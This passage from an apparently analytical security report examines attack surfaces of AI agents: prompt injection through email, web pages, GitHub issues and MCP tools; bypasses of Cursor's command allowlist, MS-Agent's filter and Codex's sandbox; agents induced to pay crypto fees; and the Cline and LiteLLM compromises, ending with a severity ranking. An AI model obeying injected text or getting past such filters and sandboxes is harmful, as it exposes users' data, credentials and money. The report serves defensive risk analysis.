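The main limit on the mcp-remote attack was that the user had to connect to a server the attacker controlled. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a copy of the official record, describes the danger as arising when mcp-remote connects to untrusted servers. The fix was harder to deploy than EchoLeak's because users had to update their own copies of mcp-remote, while Microsoft could protect all its customers at once.

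Attackers can also combine prompt injection with careless code. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's official MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Before version 2025.12.17, the server passed some tool arguments to Git without checking them. An attacker who influenced those arguments through prompt injection could run commands with the server's privileges, even though the tools were only meant for tasks like comparing two versions of a file. A second flaw let an attacker reach code outside the folder the user had approved.

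An analyst who lists only what each tool is meant to do would underestimate what an attacker can reach. Developers keep making this mistake too. GitLab's *GHSA-vcv2-r9jh-99m5* (June 2026) describes it in the MCP tools of agentic-flow, an agent project whose developers had already fixed the same kind of flaw elsewhere in the project.

### Filters and sandboxes that failed

MS-Agent, a framework from ModelScope, gives agents a shell and checks each command against a list of forbidden patterns. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) warns that an attacker can evade the list by writing a command differently. An agent that summarizes a hostile document might then run any of the attacker's commands that its privileges allow. CERT/CC notified ModelScope in January 2026 but had received no statement or patch when it disclosed the flaw in March.

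CERT/CC recommends a list of permitted commands instead. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had such a list, but attackers could get around it too. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Agent Security Paradox*, explains that Cursor trusted certain commands built into the shell, which ran without approval even if the list was empty. An attacker could inject text that made the agent use these commands to change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read. A harmless command that the user had approved could then run the attacker's code. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), the flaw affected users who let the agent run listed commands automatically, and version 2.3 fixed it.

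Sandboxes have had flaws as well. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is supposed to let the model write only inside the folder where the user started work. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes versions that could take this folder's location from the model's output. The model could then write files and run commands anywhere on the computer where the Codex process had permission. A separate block on network access still worked, which would have made stealing data much harder.

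A file changed by an agent can do damage after the agent has finished. In a Cursor flaw described in GCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), injected text could lead the agent to change Git's settings. Git would then run the attacker's code outside the sandbox the next time an ordinary action triggered it.

### Attacks that don't start with what the agent reads

Another program on the user's computer can be an attack surface. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* on four attacks that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. In one, Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could hijack Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click. A hostile extension could fake the click and have the assistant read the user's Gmail,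 Google Docs and calendar.

A web page can reach some agents even if they don't open it. A flaw in a widely used MCP software kit let a hostile page, open in a person's browser, contact an MCP server running on the same computer, according to He and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report that Oasis Security found a web page could similarly hijack an OpenClaw agent during ordinary browsing. An inventory should therefore list which other programs can contact the agent, as well as whose text the agent reads.

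The table below compares seven of these flaws. Most of the scores come from official records, including GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) for EchoLeak and GCVE's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026) for MS-Agent. The MS-Agent score comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) adds a third score for Cursor.

| Flaw | Attack surface | What must already be true | Worst outcome described | Score and scorer |
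|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Email | The employee uses Copilot, which retrieves the email | Theft of data the employee can read | 9.3 Microsoft, 7.5 NVD |
| mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514) | Login address from an MCP server | The user connects to a hostile server | Any command on the user's computer | 9.6 JFrog |
| MS-Agent (CVE-2026-2256) | Chat or outside content | The agent handles hostile text, and the command evades the filter | Any command the agent's privileges allow | 6.5 CISA |
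| Cursor (CVE-2026-22708) | Any text in the prompt | Listed commands run automatically | The attacker's code on the user's computer | 7.2 GitHub, 9.2 Tenable, 9.8 NVD |
| Codex (CVE-2025-59532) | Folder location in the model's output | The model names a folder outside the workspace | Changed files and commands outside the workspace, without network access | 8.6 GitHub |
| Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension | The user has installed a hostile extension | Access to mail, documents and calendar | High or critical, in Manifold's rating |
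| OpenClaw | A web page in the user's browser | The agent runs on the same computer | Control of the agent | Not scored here |

Manifold's rating is high by default but critical if the user lets Claude act without asking, because Claude can then read the user's data silently. This shows why an analyst should record separate worst cases with and without human approval.

### Why similar flaws get different scores

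Cursor and MS-Agent have similar vulnerabilities, in which injected text gets past a filter and reaches the shell. Yet NVD scored the severity of Cursor's at 9.8, while CISA scored MS-Agent's at 6.5. Both used CVSS 3.1 and chose identical values for how hard the attack is, differing only on the damage it could do. NVD rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, while CISA rated the harm to confidentiality and integrity as low and the harm to availability as none.

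CISA's choice is hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's description, which includes changing system files, stealing data and moving to other machines. If the confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts were all rated high, MS-Agent would also score 9.8. GitHub's advisory, as copied in OSV's *GHSA-4gc2-344q-r2rw* (2026), gives 6.5 from the same inputs as CISA, so it may not be an independent assessment.

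Scorers also disagree about individual flaws. Microsoft and NVD agreed that the EchoLeak attack was easy, but only Microsoft recorded that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could change some data. The disagreement about how far the harm extended alone accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between their scores. Microsoft gave the higher score even though the flaw was in its own product, so vendors don't necessarily play down their flaws.

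For Cursor, all three scorers rated the damage to the vulnerable system as high. GitHub and Tenable used the same CVSS 4.0 values, except that GitHub also recorded that nobody had reported an exploit. That entry, which does not measure damage, lowered GitHub's score from 9.2 to 7.2.

Version 3.1 also scores ease of attack (up to 3.9) and impact (up to about 6) separately. These two scores are more useful for ranking severity than the overall score.

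| Flaw and scorer | Overall score | Ease of attack | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-remote, JFrog | 9.6 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Cursor, NVD | 9.8 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | 9.3 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| EchoLeak, NVD | 7.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| MS-Agent, CISA | 6.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The flaws that give control of a computer have higher impact scores than the one that leaks data, except for the MS-Agent flaw, which has a doubtful rating from CISA. The conventional flaw in mcp-remote and the injection flaw in Cursor have almost the same impact score. This is consistent with the earlier argument that injected text can do about as much damage as hostile code if it reaches an unrestricted shell.

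Some records are too brief for outsiders to check the scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025) lists another flaw that discloses information through Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a score of 6.5. Its one-line description doesn't explain why this flaw scores so much lower than EchoLeak. A product's highest-scoring flaw may also have nothing to do with its model. Intruder lists a 9.8 for a flaw in Copilot's iPhone app that was caused by ordinary faulty access control.

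### Counting the flaws

Dehghantanha and Homayoun report that the LLMSmith study, an early attempt at a systematic count, found 19 remote code execution flaws in 11 frameworks. That count is now mainly of historical interest because it predates MCP.

A search of the CVE database by He and colleagues found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned MCP. Only 24 qualified. Most of the others used the same initials for something else, such as a chip component or a Linux driver. Of the 24 flaws, 14 were rated Critical, seven High, two Medium and one Low.

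| Type of flaw | Number | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 | Add a command to one that the program runs |
| Path traversal | 5 | Reach files outside the permitted folder |
| Remote code execution | 4 | Run code on the machine from elsewhere |
| DNS rebinding | 2 | Use a web page to reach a server on the visitor's computer |
| Unauthorized access | 2 | Use functions without permission |
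| Built-in credentials | 1 | Log in with a secret that is part of the software |
| Slow pattern matching | 1 | Stall the program with text that takes very long to check |
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | Run a script in somebody else's browser |
| Other | 1 | Varies |

In 18 of the 24 cases, the software failed to check input properly before using it. He and colleagues suggest that scores may be high because MCP servers often have privileged access to files, databases and other services. This would fit the view that severity depends mostly on permissions. But researchers also have more reason to look for serious flaws than trivial ones, and that alone could produce mostly high scores. With only 24 flaws, re-scoring one could move the combined Critical and High share by about four percentage points.

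In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 live MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, tested 414 of them and found 68 reportable flaws. That is about one flaw for every six servers tested, though some servers may have had several. Of the tested servers, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a standard system for granting access. Across the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that offered to run shell commands without access controls.

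A missing OAuth login isn't always dangerous, since a server may use another kind of login or offer only public information. An open shell is far more serious, although the damage depends on what else is on the machine. Some of the evidence is indirect. In one test, Padilla asked a server to contact an internal cloud service that can hold credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests that the server tried to connect but doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained them.

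Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared about three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. Many of the servers may also have been short-lived experiments, in which case breaking into them might have done little harm.

Padilla compares these results with four earlier surveys. Three analyzed samples ranging from 1,899 code repositories to 67,057 directory entries, without contacting a running server. The fourth contacted 7,973 live servers but checked only their logins. Wang and colleagues cite Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 agent skills, or roughly 8,000, had at least one vulnerability.

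These totals can't be combined into one rate, because they count different things: frameworks, CVE records, live servers and skills. They also count a flaw in a weather tool the same as one in a payment system. They show that conventional flaws are common in the software around the model, but not which attack surface can do the most damage if compromised.

### What the records leave out

A CVE mainly helps customers learn what to update. When a provider fixes a flaw in a hosted service on its own servers, customers have nothing to update, so the flaw often gets no CVE. CVE counts therefore tend to include more flaws in software that people install, such as coding agents, than in assistants that run in a provider's cloud. EchoLeak did get a CVE, although Microsoft marked it as affecting only a hosted service.

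Even flaws in installable software can be missing from public records or from searches of them. Padilla registered the 68 flaws through GitHub's advisory system, and 49 were still confidential when the results came out. The CVE search by He and colleagues would also miss an agent flaw whose description didn't mention MCP.

Excessive permissions rarely get a CVE either, because they usually come from one company's setup and not from a product that a developer could patch. This is a serious omission for a severity ranking, because if a company gives its mail assistant access to the payment system, a hostile email might cause a larger loss than any flaw in the table.

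Vulnerabilities that involve prompt injection are hard to find in the records. The records for EchoLeak, MS-Agent and Cursor use older categories such as command or code injection, so a search for CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for prompt injection, would miss all three. This may be one reason prompt injection ranked so low in OWASP's incident data, although OWASP's classifiers may have used the descriptions as well as the categories.

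Researchers also tend to look for vulnerabilities where they can earn money or attention. Security companies found EchoLeak and the flaws in mcp-remote, Cursor and Claude for Chrome, all of them in well-known or popular products. An obscure agent may have no CVEs only because nobody has examined it.

The records are also weak evidence about attacks. CISA adds a note to many CVEs about whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and for mcp-remote and the first Cursor flaw it entered "none". It did so 24 minutes after the mcp-remote record appeared and 16 minutes after the Cursor record did, so the notes are little evidence about later attacks.

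Automated forecasts can also mislead. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. In November 2026, it gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance, about 18 months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw for everyone. It gave the MS-Agent flaw only 2.1%, even though demonstration code was public.

Even a complete record of attacks would reveal little about such a small sample. If attackers exploited one in 80 software flaws, for example, the expected number exploited among the 24 MCP flaws would be 0.3. Finding none therefore wouldn't show that agents are safer than other software.

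## What real attacks have done

Software flaws show what attackers could do to agents, but there is much less evidence of what they have done. Many reports of real attacks describe only attempts, in which somebody put hostile text or code where an agent might find it. For 2026, the public record contains many attempts at prompt injection but hardly any confirmed losses of money, data or control of a computer from injection alone. The best-documented compromises reached their victims through software packages.

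### Injections on live websites

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on public websites. Most of the injected text was invisible to human visitors.

| What the text asks for | Websites | What the agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| A changed answer, such as an advertisement or a refusal | 5 | Only the ability to answer |
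| A payment or donation | 2 | Access to a payment account |
| A secret key | 1 | A key and a way to send it |
| A visit to an administrator's page | 1 | A browser, ideally one already logged in |
| Deletion of files | 1 | A shell |

One of the payment requests was for a $5,000 PayPal transfer and included the steps to complete it. An agent that can only summarize pages couldn't have made the payment. Sewani also concludes that an attack's impact depends on the agent's privileges.

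Sewani describes each injection as if it led to a real action, but names no agent that obeyed and no victim. Some of the ten injections may not be serious attacks. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is a request to repeat the word "cows". The request for a secret key mentions a "flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a puzzle.

Google published a much larger search in the same week. It covered Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. Software first looked for phrases common in injections, then Google's Gemini model judged the intent of each match, and people reviewed the output. Without the last two steps, most of the results would have been articles about prompt injection.

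The injections Google found on web pages included pranks, attempts to get assistants to recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away from a site. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase might be only a few pages.

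Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint took text shared between several sites as a sign of organized tools. Both searches started from familiar phrases, so they were bound to find mostly crude attacks. Injections that resemble social engineering might contain none of these phrases. Neither search covered email, and Google's also left out most social media.

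Attackers had become more ambitious by July. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that month that the security company Zscaler had found sites trying to get agents to pay in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes one that offered a Python library and told visiting agents to pay a license fee. Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandboxed agent with a payment tool, and four paid. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the fee, so there is no evidence that the site fooled an agent outside the test.

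Zscaler suspects that the attackers kept the fees between $1 and $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. A daily limit wouldn't stop such a payment, but it would keep each victim's loss small, so the attacker would have to fool many agents to make much money.

Criminals also appear to be preparing more attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing injection tools. The security company Bitsight studied 16 criminal forums and found that mentions of agents, indirect injection and MCP rose 67% from February through August (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*, 2026). Such counts are a poor measure of crime, however. Mentions of ransomware fell 49% on the same forums, and Bitsight attributes part of that drop to police action and to criminals moving to closed channels.

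### The LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often depend on it, so people may install it without knowing. In March 2026, attackers published two versions that stole credentials. They reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities:

1. In late February, attackers stole an access token from Trivy's project on GitHub by exploiting a badly configured automatic process, according to Akamai. The group is known as TeamPCP.
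2. On March 19, they used the token to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy component that other projects run automatically.
3. LiteLLM's build system ran a compromised copy of Trivy, which could read the keys that LiteLLM used to publish its releases.
4. On March 24, the attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages.
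5. The altered versions searched each computer for passwords, login keys and cloud credentials, and sent them to the attackers' server.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) presents the third step, the link to Trivy, as what the maintainers believe happened. They hired Google's Mandiant team to help investigate.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons why one bad component could do so much damage. All the build steps shared one environment, the publishing keys were stored there permanently, and the build accepted new versions of Trivy automatically because nobody had pinned it to a fixed version. Trivy is a scanner and doesn't need publishing keys, so giving it access to them was the same mistake as giving an agent more access than its task requires. The known attack chain did not involve prompt injection.

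The research company FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the package arrived through an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor. The second altered version ran every time Python started, and a bug made it launch copies of itself until the computer crashed. If the attackers had written it more carefully, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

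The malware also tried to install a backdoor that would remain after the package was removed. If it found credentials for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines, it tried to copy the group's secrets and put the backdoor on every machine. FutureSearch lost no user data and describes the damage it suffered as minimal.

Accounts differ on how long the altered versions were available and how many people downloaded them.

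| Source | Time online | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

The widely repeated total of 47,000 comes from the middle figure. Daniel Hnyk of FutureSearch counted the downloads in a public dataset (Willison, 2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is probably more reliable on both points because PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If LiteLLM's figure were right, PyPI would have blocked the package before anyone reported it. The two download counts work out to roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so they conflict less than they appear to.

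Neither count gives the number of victims. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, almost certainly including repeated installs by many automated systems. One company could account for hundreds of the 119,000 downloads. But a single download on a build server could expose keys to software that thousands of other people use, as happened to LiteLLM itself.

Automatic updates made the attack spread quickly. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages depending on LiteLLM would have accepted the altered versions. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it pinned its dependencies. PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing a new release. Three days would have been more than enough here, though waiting can also delay urgent security fixes.

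The attackers altered another Python package, telnyx, three days later. Datadog Security Labs advises anyone who installed an altered version of either package to assume that the attackers have every credential on the machine.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Its developers used a second agent, based on Claude, to sort the issues (problem reports) that people filed on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the sorting agent could run shell commands, which exposed the project to the kind of attack in the README example. Three accounts together give a detailed timeline: Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026); *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), by the researcher who found the flaw; and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), an outside reconstruction.

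| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline starts using the sorting agent |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan privately reports the flaw and gets no answer |
| January 28 | An unknown person files an issue with an injected instruction in its title |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly release process fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
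| February 17 | Someone uses a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program |

The sorting agent couldn't change Cline's code and had no publishing tokens. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the process that published nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the agent's shell could plant files in the cache, wait for the release process to load them, and steal its tokens, which could also publish ordinary releases. A list of the agent's official permissions would not have included this path.

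Cline tried to replace its tokens after Khan's disclosure but deleted the wrong one. On February 10, an anonymous person told Khan that some stolen tokens still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all. A week later, the intruder used the token that still worked to publish the altered version, which stayed online for about eight hours.

The altered version of Cline differed from the original only in that it installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower. Updating Cline didn't remove OpenClaw, so users had to uninstall it separately. Rizwan states that OpenClaw poses no security risk and that nobody accessed user data. The first claim is too strong, since OpenClaw can have full access to a computer and has had serious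 flaws, but it adds little danger if the user never starts it.

Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter making a point. The same account had tested a similar weakness in another company's project a day earlier, and the altered release contained no malware. The intruder seems to have copied the attack from Khan's tests, which were public on GitHub.

The evidence that the attacker got in through injection is strong but indirect. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the flaw but doesn't say that this one did. Khan calls the sorting agent the most obvious route but not a certain one. Bargury is more confident, having recovered the deleted issue from a public archive. The attacker had closed the issue and changed its title to "user error" within about five minutes, and without the archive there might have been no sign of the injection.

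Cline rated the incident as low severity because what the intruder did was mostly a nuisance. Bargury considers it as severe as an incident can get, because the token allowed the intruder to run any code on the computers of everyone who installed the update. Khan points out that tokens for Cline's editor extension, which had five million installs, were exposed in the same way until February 9. The damage stayed small because the intruder chose a harmless change, so Bargury's view is the right one for a severity ranking.

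The incident is also a reason for caution about benchmark results. The sorting agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which had resisted most single attempts in the Gray Swan benchmark, but the injection worked in every test in Khan's copy of the project. Khan doesn't report how many tests were run. The injection probably worked because an instruction to install a helper program looked like a normal part of the job.

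### Fake tools and stolen credentials

Criminals also publish their own malicious tools and wait for people to install them. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 public agent skills. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. If all of these were in that collection, they made up about 0.3% of it, far below the share that Cisco found to be vulnerable, probably because most vulnerable skills result from carelessness.

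A campaign called FakeGit used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub projects to spread malware, according to Help Net Security. More than 800 were disguised as agent skills or MCP servers so that public registries would list them. One imitated a product from the software company Docker. The other projects, nearly 90%, had nothing to do with agent tools, so the criminals seem to have added agents to an existing scheme. Neither the ESET nor the FakeGit figures include how many people installed the malware or what they lost.

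Attackers can do damage with stolen credentials alone. In August 2025, attackers used tokens they had stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot made by Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. The tokens were valid, so the attackers did not need to fool the chatbot's model.

There is also a market for stolen keys to AI services. Bitsight found a seller offering a hacking tool that runs on other people's OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, so the key's owner pays for the attack. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight couldn't verify. Revoking the key stops further charges, but the criminal keeps the information the tool has already gathered.

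In these cases the attacker uses an agent to attack somebody else. In another case, from September 2026, Spain's data protection agency announced the country's first data breach carried out by an AI agent (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*). Such incidents show what agents can do for criminals, but not which of a company's own agent surfaces is most dangerous.

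### Comparing the damage

| Case | Number affected | Persistence | What recovery takes | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web injections | No confirmed victim | As long as the page is online | Nothing known to recover | None confirmed |
| LiteLLM | Over 119,000 downloads, unknown number of victims | A backdoor could outlast the package | Cleaning machines and replacing every credential | Stolen credentials, no published total |
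| Cline | About 4,000 downloads | OpenClaw stayed until the user removed it | Updating Cline and uninstalling OpenClaw | Mostly time spent on cleanup |
| FakeGit | Unknown | Depends on the malware | Removing the malware and replacing exposed credentials | Unknown |

The LiteLLM attack was clearly the worst of the four. Even after a company replaces its stolen keys, the attacker keeps any data already copied with them. The confirmed cases therefore support the view that compromised packages and credentials have done more damage than injection alone.

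The difference probably comes more from the number of victims than from the worst case for each one. An injected instruction that reaches an unrestricted shell could run the same credential-stealing program that LiteLLM's users received. But a popular package reaches thousands of machines within hours, and many install it automatically. An injection on a web page works only when an agent visits the page, has the right tools and follows the instruction.

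Some attacks are also easier to count than others. PyPI logs every download, but nobody counts the agents that have read a hostile page, so part of the gap may come from differences in what investigators can measure.

The Cline incident is hard to classify because it apparently began with injection, continued with stolen credentials and ended as a supply-chain compromise. Listing it under all three would make one incident look like three, while listing only the last stage would omit the injection. It is clearer to count each victim separately and record where the attack entered that victim's system.

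| Victim | Where the attack came in | What the attacker could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | A public issue read by its sorting agent | Publish software in Cline's name |
| People who installed the altered Cline | A software package | Run any code under their accounts |
| LiteLLM | A security scanner in its build system | Publish software in LiteLLM's name |
| People who installed the altered LiteLLM | A software package | Steal every credential the malware could find |

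Counted this way, Cline's issue page is one of its content surfaces, and its severity includes the harm to Cline's users. Those users would classify the same event as an attack through packages. Better resistance to injection in their own agents wouldn't have protected them, but better resistance in Cline's agent might have protected Cline.

A company shouldn't divide the damage between the stages by percentage. Removing the shell, separating the caches or deleting the right token would each probably have prevented the altered release, so the company could attribute all the damage to any one of the three failures.

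### What the record leaves out

Successful injections may be much more common than public reports suggest, partly because they can look like ordinary work in the logs. A company that finds strange charges on its cloud account may replace the stolen key without learning how the thief got it. If the company does find the cause, it may prefer not to publish it.

Most of the companies that report attacks also sell protection against them. Sewani's post ends by describing how Forcepoint's products block the injections, and Zscaler, Bitsight and ESET also gain from publicity about new threats. This is a reason to check whether the companies name victims or only describe what might have happened, though their findings may still be true.

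Companies that suffer an attack have an incentive to understate it. LiteLLM reported a much shorter exposure time than PyPI did, and Cline announced that it had replaced all its tokens when one still worked. These may have been honest mistakes made under pressure, and both companies later published useful accounts of what went wrong. The most reliable figures tend to come from those who ran the affected service or checked the public records independently.

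### A rating of 100 deployed agents

Few incidents have been confirmed, but a survey of agents already in use could supplement them. The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), published in June 2026, rated 100 such agents. According to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), AIRQ scored each agent on its attack surface, blast radius and defenses. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer had the largest attack surfaces, the largest blast radii and the weakest defenses.

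The article's headline figure, that only 11% of agents "survive" a hostile document, is the share of agents in a group called "Fortified Leaders", which combine a large attack surface with strong defenses. An agent with a small attack surface would fall outside this group however safe it was, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents withstood an attack.

Tech Times calls the review independent, but Adversa AI, which published it, sells security software and testing for agents. Adversa AI also describes the rating as independent, and its method as open source, in a banner on *Grok chat history leak* (2026). Buyers can therefore examine the method, but they should treat AIRQ as one vendor's product assessment.

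Its separate score for blast radius is the most useful feature for a severity ranking. A company could use that score to compare two coding agents without mixing in how easy they are to attack. But the score covers a whole product, so it can't show whether the mailbox, the shell or a package is the most dangerous way in.

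## Ranking the surfaces of one example agent

The example assistant has 17 attack surfaces, and their severity depends on a few details missing from the inventory. Suppose the company has 200 employees, each with a copy of the assistant on their own computer. The shell has all the rights of the employee's account. Every copy uses the same cloud token, which has administrator rights and is stored in a file that the shell can read. The assistant can also send email and pay suppliers through the company's bank. All text goes into one prompt, and no check depends on where the text came from. A cautious company wouldn't allow this much, but a permissive starting point makes the effect of each restriction easy to see.

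### Five severity tiers

The company can sort outcomes into five tiers without giving them points.

| Tier | Worst outcome | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of a computer or the cloud account | Running the attacker's own code, or creating administrator accounts |
| 2 | Irreversible action or payment | Sending money, or messages in the company's name |
| 3 | Bulk data theft | Copying a mailbox, a document collection or a database |
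| 4 | Limited leak | Revealing a few details or files |
| 5 | Wrong answer | Misleading an employee who checks before acting |

Control ranks first because an attacker who has it can usually cause the other four outcomes too. The order of tiers 2 and 3 is a judgment. Data theft is also irreversible, and a hospital would probably rank the theft of its patient records above a false payment. This assistant can pay any amount, so payments rank above data theft here.

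A wrong answer belongs in tier 5 only if somebody checks it. If the assistant reports false bank details for a supplier and an employee pays a thief as a result, the outcome is in tier 2.

Dehghantanha lists typical impacts for each surface, such as leakage and policy bypass for prompts. The list is a useful start, but a prompt can do far more damage in an assistant with an open shell, so the company has to trace its own worst cases.

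### The ranking before any restrictions

Text from any content surface can reach the shell, and most of the other surfaces give an attacker at least that much access. As a result, 15 of the 17 surfaces are in tier 1. The table ranks tied surfaces by how many employees one successful attack directly affects, from most to fewest. Surfaces that still tie share a position.

An attacker with a shell can install something that outlasts the session, whichever way they got in. The persistence column therefore shows whether the same source can be used to attack again after the company has cleaned the affected computers.

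| Position | Surface | Tier | Employees affected at once | Can it strike again? | What the company has to rebuild or reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Packages, plugins and the model | 1 | All | Yes, while bad updates continue | All computers and credentials |
| 1–6 | System prompt and harness | 1 | All | Yes, until somebody restores a clean version | All computers and credentials |
| 1–6 | Gateway | 1 | All | Yes, until the company closes the gap | All computers and credentials |
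| 1–6 | MCP tool registration | 1 | All | Yes, while the server stays connected | All computers and credentials |
| 1–6 | MCP tool descriptions | 1 | All | Yes, while the server stays connected | All computers and credentials |
| 1–6 | Cloud token | 1 | All, through the cloud account | Yes, through accounts the attacker created | The cloud account |
| 7–12 | Document index | 1 | Those whose questions match | Yes, until somebody corrects the document | Affected computers, cloud account |
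| 7–12 | Code repository | 1 | Those who use the changed code | Yes, until somebody reverses the change | Affected computers, cloud account |
| 7–12 | Shared mailbox | 1 | Those whose assistant reads the email | Yes, at the next reading | Affected computers, cloud account |
| 7–12 | Web pages | 1 | Those whose assistant opens the page | Yes, at the next visit | Affected computers, cloud account |
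| 7–12 | MCP tool outputs | 1 | Those whose assistant calls the tool | Yes, while the server returns the text | Affected computers, cloud account |
| 7–12 | Peer agents | 1 | Unknown, assumed to match tool outputs | Unknown | Affected computers, cloud account |
| 13–15 | Long-term memory | 1 | One | Yes, until somebody deletes the entry | One computer, cloud account |
| 13–15 | Shell | 1 | One | No | One computer, cloud account |
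| 13–15 | Employee requests | 1 | One | Yes, while the attacker has the login | One computer, cloud account |
| 16 | Logs and monitoring | 3 | All whose prompts it records | Yes, until somebody restores it | The monitoring system |
| 17 | Document search | 3 | Those whose files leak | Yes, until somebody fixes the access rules | The access rules |

Reversibility is poor throughout, since no repair recovers data that an attacker has already copied.

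The logs are in tier 3 because they contain copies of prompts and the company runs the monitoring software on a separate machine. The entry for document search covers only broken access rules, since the index entry already covers planted documents. Document search would move to tier 1 if one of the leaked files contained an administrator's password.

The order within tier 1 is weak because all copies share one administrator token, so an attack on a single employee's memory can still end with control of the company's whole cloud account. The first 15 surfaces are nearly tied on the most severe outcome.

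### Evidence and likelihood

The evidence that each surface can lead to its worst outcome ranges from real attacks to reasoning alone. The likelihoods below are rough judgments about this invented company and don't affect the ranking above.

| Surface | Strongest evidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Packages, plugins and the model | Real attack: LiteLLM | Low for one package, higher across hundreds |
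| System prompt and harness | Product flaw: Eclipse Theia | Low, usually needs inside access |
| Gateway | Product flaw: OpenClaw | Low if only employees can reach it |
| MCP tool registration | Controlled test, for data theft | Low, needs control of a server |
| MCP tool descriptions | Controlled test, for data theft | Low, needs control of a server |
| Cloud token | Real attack: Drift's tokens, for data theft | Medium |
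| Document index | Reasoning only | Low, needs an employee's access |
| Code repository | Product flaw: Eclipse Theia | Medium if outsiders contribute code |
| Shared mailbox | Product flaw: EchoLeak, for data theft | Medium, anyone can try repeatedly |
| Web pages | Product flaw: MoviePilot | Medium, anyone can publish a page |
| MCP tool outputs | Product flaw: Context7 | Medium |
| Peer agents | Reasoning only | Unknown |
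| Long-term memory | Controlled test, for altered memory | Medium, through other surfaces |
| Shell | Real attack, probably: Cline | Depends on where the text enters |
| Employee requests | Product flaw: GitLab | Low, needs a login |
| Logs and monitoring | Reasoning only | Low |
| Document search | Reasoning only | Medium, since a mistake is enough |

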